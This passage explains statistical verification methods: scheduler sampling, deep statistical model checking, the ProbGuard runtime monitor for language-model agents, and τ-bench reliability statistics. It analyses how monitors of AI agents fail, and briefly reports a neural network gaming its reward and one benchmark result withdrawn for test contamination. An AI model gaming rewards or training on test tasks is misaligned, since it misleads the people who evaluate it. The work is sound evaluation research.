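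PRISM was faster on WLAN, where it could store a very regular model compactly. In the largest CSMA model, only some executions of the algorithm found a scheduler that exceeded the limit of 0.95. The others found none in up to ten attempts and returned "probably true" when the correct answer was "false". For the largest robot grid, the algorithm also returned "probably true" for a limit of 0.95. Henriques and colleagues calculated that the real maximum was below 0.966, which doesn't establish whether that answer was right.

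The algorithm did much worse on randomly generated models with no structure. After five hours, the best schedulers it had found typically reached a probability of about 20 percent, although more than 60 percent was possible in most cases. It also had to store a growing table of choices, because no part of these models mattered more than the rest.

Henriques and colleagues offer a proof that each round improves the scheduler. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, object that the search does not in general converge on the best one. One limitation is that the search covers only schedulers whose choices depend on the current state alone. Suppose a plan fails only if the network delays the first message and drops the second, and the model is in the same state before both. A scheduler that remembers the first choice can cause this failure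 every time, but one without memory can cause it at most a quarter of the time, by choosing between the two actions with equal probability. After step 6, the scheduler always makes the same choice in the same state, so it never causes the failure. The modeller can solve this by adding the first choice to the description of the state, which makes the model larger.

Legay and colleagues also point out that errors accumulate over repeated tests, so "false" answers can be wrong too. Errors could have accumulated this way when CIRCA's planner submitted one plan after another. Henriques and colleagues required strong evidence before accepting either verdict, so the accumulation probably had little effect on their results, but it would matter in a search with thousands of attempts.

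### Schedulers stored as a single number

A table with one choice per state can need as much memory as the exact method that simulation was meant to avoid. Legay and colleagues developed lightweight scheduler sampling, which identifies each scheduler by a single whole number instead of a table.

Whenever a run reaches an open choice, the program feeds the scheduler's number and the current state into a hash function, which scrambles them into a seed for a random number generator. The generator's output determines the choice. The same scheduler therefore always makes the same choice in the same state, while a scheduler with a different number makes unrelated choices. A second generator, with a new seed for every run, produces the chance events. The program can thus simulate one scheduler thousands of times without storing any of its choices.

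For a scheduler with memory, the program hashes the whole sequence of states so far. It updates the hash one step at a time, so this takes no extra memory either. A simpler design that used the scheduler's number to generate a fixed list of choices would make the fifth choice the same whatever had happened in the first four steps.

MODES, the tool Budde and colleagues describe in their 2020 paper, picks many of these numbers at random, each of which identifies a scheduler. It estimates the probability under each scheduler and reports the lowest and highest estimates. If 1 percent of schedulers are close to the worst, 300 random ones have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But if the failure needs 20 particular choices in 20 different states, only one scheduler in a million makes them all, and sampling a scheduler is no more likely to find the failure than making each choice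 at random during a run. The advantage of sampling schedulers is that once MODES finds one that makes all 20 choices, every run under it fails, so the danger can't be missed.

### Why the most extreme estimate is biased

Suppose the open choices make no difference, so a plan succeeds with probability 0.5 under every scheduler. A program tries 1,000 schedulers with 100 runs each. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, and the highest of the 1,000 estimates is typically about 0.66 and the lowest about 0.34. A user would wrongly conclude that the environment's choices matter a great deal. This is another case of the winner's curse. Legay and colleagues note that with a fixed number of runs per scheduler, the highest estimate tends towards 1 and the lowest towards 0 as the number of schedulers grows, provided some of the true probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

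Their correction requires all the estimates to be accurate at once. For M schedulers, an allowed error of e and a total chance d that any estimate is further off, each scheduler needs

n = ln(2 / (1 − (1 − d)^(1/M))) / (2e²)

runs. With e and d both 0.01, a single scheduler needs 26,492 runs, the same as in Hoeffding's formula. With 4,000 schedulers, each needs 67,937. That is only about 2.6 times as many per scheduler, but the total comes to more than 270 million runs.

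MODES also has a two-phase method that takes less computation. It first tries every scheduler and picks the one with the most extreme result, then estimates that scheduler's probability again from new runs. In the example above, the scheduler that scored 0.66 would probably score close to 0.5 the second time, because the new runs are independent of the lucky ones in the first phase.

D'Argenio and colleagues reduce the work further by dropping weak schedulers early. With a budget of 100,000 runs per round, their method begins with about 317 schedulers and 317 runs of each. If the best of these has an estimated probability of 0.2, the next round gives 20,000 new schedulers five runs each and keeps every scheduler that produced the event at least once. Each later round divides the same budget among the remaining schedulers and then drops the worse half, so the number of runs per scheduler keeps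 growing. On a WLAN model, each estimate took 1.2 million runs, compared with 270 million when every scheduler got the same number. The results were very close to the exact values.

The method also worked on a puzzle in which six tourists have to agree on a meeting place, a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states. It estimated the minimum probabilities of meeting within 20 and 25 steps as 0.496 and 0.745, close to the true values of 0.5 and 0.75. But in a model of computers that pass a token around until only one of them holds it, the estimates missed the true extremes by more than the stated margin of error.

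That can happen because all these corrections concern the schedulers the program has tried. They limit the error in the estimate for the best one found, but not the distance between it and the best one that exists. Budde and colleagues tested MODES on a wireless network whose true range was known from exact checking. The table shows the probability that the protocol fails within four rounds:

| Schedulers tried | Lowest | Highest |
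|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.363 |
| 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.383 |
| All (exact) | 0.028 | 0.472 |

The stated margin of error was about 0.006, but the highest estimate was 0.089 too low even with 1,000 schedulers. A user without the exact answer could not have known this. D'Argenio and colleagues call the lack of any confidence statement about the true extreme an important open problem.

Like the learning algorithm, scheduler sampling can therefore show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe. It can still show whether the open choices matter. In Budde and colleagues' model of a database with backup components, a repairman who could fix one part at a time chose which to fix first. Of only 20 sampled repair strategies, the worst was about twice as likely as the best to end in a system failure. Choosing repairs at random gave a single probability between the two, which didn't show that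 the strategy mattered.

### When a neural network makes the choices

If the open choices belong to an agent that has learned to make them, no search is necessary. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, used a trained neural network as the scheduler. The simulator gives the network the current state and the network returns an action, so the only remaining uncertainty is random. Their extended study, *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022), describes the experiments in detail.

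The test was Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game in which a car has to reach a finish line without hitting a wall. At each step, the driver can change the car's horizontal and vertical speed by at most one unit each, which gives nine possible actions. The test simulated a slippery road by making the action fail 20 percent of the time, leaving the car at its previous speed. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units and learned by trial and error, with a reward of 100 for finishing and a penalty of 20 to 50 for crashing.

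These rewards differ from the goal people care about, which is to finish without crashing. With larger penalties, the network learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones it learned to crash quickly. Gros and colleagues therefore directly estimated the probabilities of crashing and of finishing from every square of the track, with an error of at most 0.01 at 95 percent confidence per square. If they had picked the actions at random, the estimated chance of finishing would have been below 0.1 almost everywhere, whatever the network had learned.

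The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest track but above 0.5 in large areas of the other two. The maps also showed faults that were not apparent from the average reward during training. On one track, increasing the training from 70,000 to 90,000 practice drives raised the average reward slightly, but the chance of finishing fell below 0.25 in an area near the start. On a ring-shaped track, a network that always practised from the starting line found one route early and never learned to drive on the other side of the ring.

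For one track, Gros and colleagues made the road more slippery, so that half of all actions failed. They then compared the network with the best possible driver, which they calculated exactly. The network matched the best driver only near the finish line. Elsewhere, much of its poor performance came from its choice of actions and could have been avoided despite the slippery road.

When Gros and colleagues enlarged a track until the model had almost 150 million states, the number of runs needed per square barely rose, although each run took longer. The quality of the network had a larger effect. Networks that nearly always crashed or nearly always finished took few runs to assess, and mediocre networks took the most, because the statistical method used more runs when the results varied more.

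A map with hundreds of estimates again has the problem of extremes. At 95 percent confidence, up to one square in 20 may be off by more than 0.01, so it is worth estimating the square that looks most dangerous again from new runs. A neural network determines only the agent's choices. If the track had a second car whose driver's behavior was unknown, the simulation would again need a scheduler, or data from which to estimate that behavior.

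### Assumptions stated in logic

Another approach is to state what the environment may do and check that the plan works in every permitted case. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) defines an environment strategy as a rule that determines the environment's next response from the agent's actions so far. A proper assumption is a non-empty set of such strategies, and a plan is acceptable if it achieves the goal against every strategy in the set.

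A logical formula can express an assumption only if the environment could make it true whatever the agent did. This rule prevents a planner from assuming that its task will be completed. For example, "If the robot moves from room 1, it ends up in room 1 or room 4" is allowed, but "The robot will eventually deliver the coffee" is not, because the robot might never deliver it.

Requiring a plan to work under an assumption is slightly different from requiring it to guarantee "if the assumption holds, the goal is achieved". Suppose the weather is settled before the robot acts, and the assumption is "if it rains, the robot takes an umbrella". Only weather that is always dry guarantees this, since the robot might leave the umbrella behind. Let the goal be "if it rains, the robot doesn't take an umbrella". Under the assumption, it never rains, so every plan achieves the goal, even "always take an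 umbrella". But that plan violates the if-then statement on a rainy day, when the assumption's formula is true and the goal is false. Aminof and colleagues prove that if any plan works under the assumption, at least one plan also satisfies the if-then statement, so existing planning methods for such statements can still find a solution. However, the computation can be enormous. In the standard logic for statements about time, even deciding whether a formula is a proper assumption can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length.

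Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, make the problem smaller by checking only the agent's decisions. They identify every kind of information the agent's program can receive and use a model checker to explore all combinations. For the coffee robot, they might verify that it never enters the laboratory while it believes that someone is inside, whatever its sensors report. This guarantee covers the robot's choices but not their effects. If engineers can also show that the sensors always detect people, the two results together imply that the robot never enters an occupied laboratory. The claim about the sensors is then an explicit assumption that readers can question, whereas in a simulator it might be hidden in the code.

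Like the estimates for goal-plan trees, this method covers every possible environment, but it doesn't have to weight them because it requires the agent to behave properly in all of them. It has no sampling error, and it would find the failure that needs 20 particular choices. It can also establish that a system is safe, which neither the learning algorithm nor scheduler sampling can do.

Checking a plan without probabilities gives no information about how often anything happens. A plan that fails once in a million executions and a plan that fails half the time both violate "the plan always succeeds". CIRCA's original verifier had the same limitation. Weaker assumptions about chance don't help much. For example, a planner can assume that a coffee machine will eventually work if the robot keeps pressing the button, which guarantees that Sam gets coffee at some point. But the guarantee is the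 same whether the machine works nine times out of ten or once in 10,000 attempts, and Sam needs an estimate that uses probabilities to know which kind of machine the office has.

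## Learning a model of an agent from its recorded traces

Nobody can write down in advance how likely a language-model agent is to take each possible step. One solution is to record the agent at work and estimate the probabilities from its traces. Wang and Wei (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, used this approach to build ProbGuard, a monitor that follows an agent while it works and intervenes when the agent becomes too likely to break a safety rule.

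The main example is a household agent that puts water on to boil and then gets a second task, such as fetching a package from the porch. The agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that only checks for violations would react after ten minutes, but ProbGuard estimates the risk from the moment the agent leaves.

### From traces to a Markov chain

Experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for the rule. For the stove rule, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the agent has been away for the full ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a symbolic state, and the experts remove the impossible states. The model ignores everything else, including what is in the pot.

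ProbGuard then counts how often one state follows another in the recorded traces. In the published example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, which gives a probability of 16.85 percent. These frequencies define a Markov chain.

The chain is small enough for PRISM to calculate the probability of staying safe exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on turns it off 70 percent of the time, stays there 20 percent of the time, and leaves 10 percent of the time. An agent that is away returns 50 percent of the time, stays away 40 percent of the time, and passes the limit 10 percent of the time. If turning the stove off ends the danger, the chances of a violation from the kitchen (k) and from elsewhere (a) satisfy

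k = 0.2k + 0.1a

a = 0.5k + 0.4a + 0.1

The solution is k = 0.023 and a = 0.186. The agent therefore has a 98 percent chance of staying safe while it is in the kitchen and an 81 percent chance once it leaves. If the user sets the minimum at 90 percent, ProbGuard intervenes as soon as the agent leaves the kitchen. It can stop the agent or warn it in its prompt, giving the rule, the current state and the evidence of risk.

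This is exact verification again, but the probabilities that go into the calculation are estimates.

Traffic rules often include a deadline. For example, once the light is green and the way is clear, a car must start moving within ten seconds. The car's position and the light's colour don't show how much time is left, so Wang and Wei add a countdown to the state. It starts when the light turns green and stops if the car moves. If it runs out, the chain enters a permanent violation state. The monitor calculates the probability of never reaching that state, as it does for the stove.

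### Tests on driving and household tasks

The driving tests used Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. Wang and Wei recorded 30 traces for each of seven scenarios and measured how many seconds before a violation ProbGuard gave its first warning. They compared it with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close quantities such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. The table shows three settings of ProbGuard, which warns when the probability of staying safe falls below the stated threshold, and the strictest setting of REDriver:

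| Rule | ProbGuard, 0.3 | ProbGuard, 0.5 | ProbGuard, 0.7 | REDriver, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop for a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| Avoid collisions | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| Stop for a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| Stop for a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| Avoid collisions | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
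| Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

At a threshold of 0.7, ProbGuard gave long warnings but also raised an alarm in every safe test, which makes the warnings less impressive. Its false-alarm rate was 75 percent at 0.5 and zero at 0.3. At 0.3, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One of those came 0.01 seconds before, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs to calculate a probability. REDriver's strictest setting gave earlier warnings than ProbGuard at 0.3 in three scenarios and later ones in two. Wang and Wei don't report REDriver's false-alarm rate, so the table doesn't show which monitor is better.

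The household tests used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, in a simulated home. Wang and Wei again learned each chain from 30 traces:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
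| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by the same proportion. With a threshold of 0.9, stopping left 6 percent of the original unsafe runs and 18 percent of the completed tasks, so the chain did contain information about danger. With a threshold of 0.3, the figures were 72 and 82 percent, only slightly better than chance. Warnings worked much better than stopping, leaving 35 percent of the unsafe runs and 80 percent of the completed tasks.

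Wang and Wei also compared ProbGuard with AgentSpec, which checks handwritten rules after each action. They report that ProbGuard used 12 percent less language-model text, but they do not report which monitor prevented more violations. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites the 65 percent reduction. It gives seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, because each is based on one or two studies in narrow domains.

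### Small errors over many steps

Suppose that 2 of 100 recorded visits to a state led directly to failure. The estimated risk is 2 percent per step, and the risk of failing within ten such steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. But the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the per-step risk runs from 0.24 to 7.0 percent, which puts the ten-step risk between 2 and 52 percent. PRISM could calculate the 18 percent figure to more decimal places, but that would not narrow the interval.

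Errors can grow even more when an agent stays in one state for a long time. Suppose that at each step it has a 0.01 percent chance of finishing safely and a 0.01 percent chance of failing, and otherwise stays where it is. It will eventually fail half the time. If the estimated chance of failing is 0.02 percent, an error of 0.01 percentage points, the model predicts failure two-thirds of the time. The driving chains had this problem because the car remained in the same symbolic state more than 99.9 percent of the time.

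Wang and Wei give a statistical guarantee that accounts for this growth. If the recordings contain enough visits to every state, the probability calculated from the chain is within a chosen distance of the true one, with a chosen confidence. The required number of visits grows with the square of a factor that measures how much the chain magnifies errors. This factor was between 1 and 481 for the household chains and between 10 million and 100 million for the driving chains.

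The household chains needed between 530 and about 100,000 traces for a margin of 0.1 at 95 percent confidence. For driving, Wang and Wei used a weaker guarantee that covers only one rule at a time and needs 185 to 1,016 traces. They recorded 30 traces in each case and acknowledge that the guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the chains they tested.

Hoeffding's formula also gives 185 runs for estimating the failure rate by running the agent repeatedly and counting failures, with the same margin and confidence. The numbers match because a chain built from plain frequencies gives the same overall failure rate as direct counting, provided that every trace starts in the same state and continues until it succeeds or fails. The chain therefore adds no information about that rate. For example, if ten traces contain 40 visits to a risky state and two of those visits end in failure, the chain predicts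 four visits per run and a 5 percent risk of failure per visit. Multiplying these gives 20 percent, the same as two failed traces out of ten.

### What the states leave out

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, which isn't true in the stove example. An agent that left the kitchen a moment ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same symbolic state, because neither has been away for ten minutes. If 5 of 100 recorded minutes away from the stove ended with the agent passing the limit, the chain gives both agents a 5 percent risk in the next minute. The real risk is zero for the first agent and may be close to 100 percent for the second. A countdown like the one in the traffic rules would fix this.

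Held-out traces, which were not used to build the chain, can reveal the mistake if the visits to each state are grouped by what happened earlier. If agents that have been away longer go on to break the rule more often, the state is missing information needed to predict failures. Comparing the predicted failure rate with the rate in new traces would not reveal this, because the chain reproduces the overall rate of the traces it came from even when its states are badly chosen, and new traces from the same agent will usually have a similar rate.

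*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a tool called TraceToChain that automates this test. It checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves predictions enough to justify the more complicated model. It also compares predicted and observed finishing times for successful runs. On 15 sets of artificial traces in which the previous state did matter, the check on the previous state detected the problem in all 15 and the comparison of finishing times in none. For the stove, however, looking one state further back would identify an agent that has just left but wouldn't distinguish the second minute from the ninth.

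The same study built chains from 200 traces for each of seven simulated agents and tested them on 200 others. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by any given step was never off by more than 0.053. But Markov chains had generated all of these traces, so the result shows that the method can recover a chain when one exists, but not whether real agents behave like Markov chains.

Another option is to learn the states from the data. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort actions and results into categories, then applies an algorithm that merges two points in the traces only if similar things happen afterwards. Given enough traces to show the difference, this method could in principle separate the early minutes from the late ones without an expert's help.

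### When the agent or its surroundings change

A chain also assumes that the probabilities stay the same during a run and after the recording ends. A new version of the language model can change them, and so can the monitor's warnings. ProbGuard's chains describe an agent that receives no warnings, so they don't show how likely a violation is after the agent has read a warning.

Developers can test this assumption by building the chain from older traces and checking it on the newest ones, and by comparing early steps with late steps in the same traces. But small samples can hide important changes. A rise from 2 failures in 100 visits to 6 in 100 could easily be chance, yet if it were real, the risk of at least one failure over ten such steps would have risen from 18 to 46 percent.

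### Transitions that never occurred

With plain frequencies, a transition that never appears in the traces gets a probability of zero. If no recorded trace contains a collision, the chain predicts that the car will never crash, although 30 collision-free traces can rule out only a collision rate above about 10 percent.

Wang and Wei correct the household chains with Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every transition the experts consider possible. If 100 visits to a state led to three possible next states 98, 2 and 0 times, the smoothed probabilities are 99/103, 3/103 and 1/103. Transitions the experts rule out, such as reaching the destination after a collision, stay at zero.

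Smoothing can have a large effect when an agent rarely leaves a state. Suppose the agent stays put in 9,999 of 10,000 recorded steps, finishes safely in one, and never fails. Plain frequencies give an eventual failure rate of zero. Adding one observation to each transition makes two safe exits and one failure, so the rate becomes 33 percent. Adding 0.1 instead gives 8 percent, so the result depends almost entirely on a number the modeller chose. For the driving chains, where smoothing made the guarantee impractical, Wang and Wei went back to plain frequencies, which give zero probability to any transition missing from the traces.

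Held-out traces can show whether the amount of smoothing is reasonable. If 1 percent of their steps are transitions absent from the original traces, the chain should have given such transitions a total probability of about 1 percent. A state that no trace has visited is harder to model, because there are no observations to smooth.

### When a learned chain needs fewer traces

A chain can reduce the number of runs needed when testers can start the agent in the middle of a task. Suppose that 1 percent of runs reach a risky state and 1 percent of visits to that state end in failure, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs from the beginning and another 1,000 from the risky state, testers can expect about ten arrivals and ten failures, enough for a rough estimate of both probabilities. With 2,000 ordinary runs, there is an 82 percent chance of seeing no failures at all. The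 saving depends on the agent behaving the same way in the risky state whether it got there on its own or testers put it there. An agent that got there through a series of mistakes may behave worse.

A chain can also be used to estimate things nobody planned to measure when recording the traces, such as how likely the agent is to succeed with twice as many steps. Direct counting would need new, longer runs. The accuracy of the chain's estimate depends on how closely the extra steps resemble the earlier ones.

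If testers can run the system as often as they want, direct sampling is usually better than learning a model. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, gave the two methods the same computing time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, on a set of standard test systems. Direct sampling was significantly more accurate. The learned chains did well on systems with few states, such as random models with eight, but were sometimes far off on larger ones. In one protocol, in which computers elect a leader, the true probability of success jumps after certain rounds. Direct sampling reproduced this pattern, but the learned chain predicted a smooth rise and was badly wrong for rounds three to five. When the event was very rare, the learned chains put its probability at zero, and direct sampling did not give a useful estimate either.

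Some systems can't be restarted thousands of times. Wang and colleagues also studied a water purification plant, for which they had a single long recording. They learned chains for three sensors and tested them on 7,000 readings from another day. On average, the chains assigned the actual next reading a probability of at least 97 percent. But these readings change slowly, so a model that always predicted "no change" might have done nearly as well. Accuracy on the next reading is also weak evidence that a model can estimate the chance of a fault over the next month.

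## Language-model agents tested repeatedly against simulated users

Testers who can restart an agent at will can skip the learned chain and count successes directly. For a customer-service agent, this requires a customer who can repeat the same conversation many times. In 2024 Sierra, a company that builds such agents, introduced τ-bench, a test in which a second language model plays the customer (tau stands for "tool-agent-user"). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and the first results. Its first author, Shunyu Yao, is not the Yao who studied goal-plan trees.

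### A customer, a policy and a database

The agent works for an invented shop or airline. It has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. The shop's database contains 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The customer model follows an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so Davis will take whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

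A run counts as a success if it passes two checks. The final database must be identical to the correct one, which here shows a return request for the bottle and no other change. The agent's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one final database is correct, however the conversation goes. The checks are fast and objective, but they miss some faults. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without asking Davis to confirm breaks the policy but can still pass.

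The database always responds to the same action in the same way, so runs of one task differ only because the language models word their messages differently. The success rate on a task is therefore a satisfaction probability, and the customer model is the uncertain part of the environment model. The benchmark's overall score averages these rates over 115 shop tasks or 50 airline tasks, giving each task equal weight however often real customers make that kind of request. Like the "average" value of the sand-castle plan, the score mixes two kinds of weighting.

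The best agent in 2024, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2 percent of runs in the shop and 35.2 percent at the airline. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 44.2 percent in the shop and 34.7 percent at the airline. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate at the airline, which has complicated rules about baggage and refunds, fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent. In the shop it fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent, so most of the successes there probably came from common sense.

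The researchers read 40 failed runs from the shop and blamed the agent for 36 and a typo or ambiguity in the customer's instruction for the other four. In one of the agent's failures, a customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter, and the agent picked the wrong one from the stock list.

### Harder versions

In *τ²-Bench*, Barres and Dong (2025) gave the customer tools as well. In their telephone-company tasks, some actions are available only to the customer, so the agent has to explain what to do and wait for the result. Agents did significantly worse this way than when they controlled everything themselves. The tools also limit what the customer model can make up, because its behaviour has to fit what it can observe.

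Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added spoken conversations and banking tasks. In the banking tasks, the agent has to find its instructions among 698 documents, and an average task draws on 18.6 of them. By then, the best models routinely succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on the airline, shop and telephone tasks, but the best score on the banking tasks was 25.5 percent, from GPT-5.2. Giving the agent the right documents raised the best score only to about 40 percent, so searching was only part of the difficulty. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* put the record in May 2026 at 37.4 percent, from GPT-5.5. Much stronger models have come out since. In August, Pinecone (2026) announced that agents using its search product did better on these tasks than agents using the leading models alone.

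The 2026 release also repaired many of the old tasks. According to Princeton University's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or instructions that contradict the policy. If a task's key is wrong, an agent that does the right thing can fail every time, however many times it runs. Yao and colleagues had looked for such faults by running a GPT-4 Turbo agent more than 40 times on each shop task and inspecting the tasks it rarely or never solved. This is a sensible way to find keys that reject good answers, but it is unlikely to find a key that accepts a bad answer the agent often gives.

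### When every attempt has to succeed

An agent that handles the same request thousands of times has to get it right consistently. Yao and colleagues therefore defined pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It makes sense when a test can pick out the program that works, but a later success does little to help a customer whose booking the agent has already cancelled by mistake.

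If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. In practice p is unknown, and testers have c successes in n trials. Raising c/n to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average. The unbiased estimate for one task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. With 6 successes in 8 trials, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.21. Raising the observed success rate, 0.75, to the fourth power gives 0.32 instead.

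Two trials of a task that succeeds half the time illustrate the reason for the difference. The true pass^2 is 0.25. The unbiased estimate is 1 when both trials succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25. The simpler method also gives 1 when both succeed, but it gives 0.25 when exactly one does, which happens half the time, so it averages 0.375. For a task with p = 0.75 and eight trials, the true pass^4 is 0.32 and the simpler method averages 0.39.

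The unbiased estimate is still rough for any single task. When k equals n, it can only be 0 or 1. It becomes useful when testers average it over many tasks.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Testers have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and the agent succeeds on one every time and on the other half the time. The average success rate is 0.75, and 0.75⁴ is 0.32. But the first task has a pass^4 of 1 and the second has a pass^4 of 0.0625, so the benchmark's pass^4 is 0.53. For a given average success rate p, pass^k can be anywhere from p^k, if all tasks are equally hard, to p, if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

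The published results are far above the lower end of that range. If all the shop tasks had been equally hard for GPT-4o, its 61 percent success rate would have meant a pass^8 of about 2 percent. The actual figure was just under 25 percent, so the agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. GPT-5.5 had a pass^4 of 20.6 percent on the bank tasks, compared with the 2 percent expected if they had all been equally hard.

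Dividing pass^4 by the ordinary success rate gives the chance that an agent that has just succeeded on a randomly chosen task would succeed on it three more times in a row. At the bank, this chance was 36 percent for GPT-5.2, which had a pass^4 of 9.3 percent, and 55 percent for GPT-5.5. The newer model was therefore more consistent on the tasks it could do, and it also solved more tasks.

Pass^k gives the chance that k customers all get what they want when they all bring the same randomly chosen request. In the example with two tasks, that chance is 0.53 for four customers. If each customer instead brings one of the two requests at random, the chance that all four succeed is 0.75⁴, or 0.32.

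### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Eight runs of 50 airline tasks produce 400 results, but they are not independent, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If the agent misunderstands the rule about refunds, it may fail the refund task all eight times, and those failures should count as closer to one independent result than to eight. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) from the first section assumes independent results, so it should not be used here with n = 400.

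The usual remedy is to cluster the errors by task, which means treating each task's success rate as a single observation. With m tasks and the same number of runs for each, the standard error is

√( Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / (m(m − 1)) )

where yᵢ is the success rate on task i and ȳ is the average over all tasks. The same formula works for pass^k, with each task's estimate of pass^k in place of its success rate.

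Suppose the agent always succeeds on half of all possible tasks and succeeds half the time on the others. The table shows the typical clustered standard error for different ways of spending the runs:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.061 |
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.031 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.022 |

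The naive formula gives a standard error of 0.022 for any 400 runs, which is correct only if each run uses a different task. With 50 tasks, even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 0.035, because the tasks are a small sample. Repeating tasks is still popular because somebody has to write each new instruction and check that it has a single correct outcome, whereas a conversation with GPT-4o in 2024 cost about 61 cents, including the customer's side. Repeated runs of the same task are also the only way to estimate pass^k.

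Clustering is appropriate for estimating how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. If people care only about those 50 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the standard error for eight runs of each falls to 0.018. A developer checking whether an update broke anything might use the smaller figure, while a company choosing an agent for its own customers needs the larger one.

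The half-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on the airline tasks is too small to show which model is better. With three runs of each of the 50 tasks, the standard error of GPT-4o's score would be between 4 and 7 percentage points, depending on how closely the runs of each task agreed.

Small benchmarks also leave a wide confidence interval for an agent's success rate, even when it makes no mistakes. Removing the faulty airline tasks leaves 26, which Princeton lists separately as *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. If an agent solved all 26 once, the Clopper-Pearson interval would run from 87 to 100 percent, assuming the 26 were a random sample of such tasks. Princeton's page also scores consistency, predictability, robustness and safety separately from accuracy, so readers can distinguish an agent that is usually right from one that behaves the same way each time.

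The "confidence intervals" on Princeton's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Retail*, are the lowest and highest scores an agent got when testers repeated the whole benchmark. More runs narrow a confidence interval, but they can only widen this range or leave it unchanged. With two repetitions, the range has about an even chance of containing the agent's long-run average on those tasks. The range also doesn't reflect the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

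All these calculations assume that the agent has not seen the tasks before. In December 2025 the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline* removed one agent's results because the worked examples in its instructions included tasks from the test. An agent's score on tasks it has already seen is poor evidence of how it will perform on others, and no standard-error formula can correct for that.

### Simulated customers and real ones

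The customer model also makes mistakes. In the lamp task, it approved the lamp that the agent recommended without checking for the features the customer was supposed to want. In another task, it had no information about the shop's limit of one exchange, and it agreed to exchange one item immediately, which would prevent the second from being exchanged. Yao and colleagues acknowledge these limits but point out that real customers don't know a shop's policies either, and that an agent should be able to cope with customers of all kinds. That is a fair reason to include such customers, but it doesn't establish how often they should appear, and the success rate depends on that frequency.

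Researchers can measure this model error by replacing the customer model with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this for τ-bench while keeping the agent and the success check the same, so any difference in the success rate, apart from chance, must come from the customers. The people and the customer models also filled in a survey about how well the agent had done, which the database check can't measure. The study found that people and models behaved differently as customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also used τ-bench, concludes that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human users in such tests.

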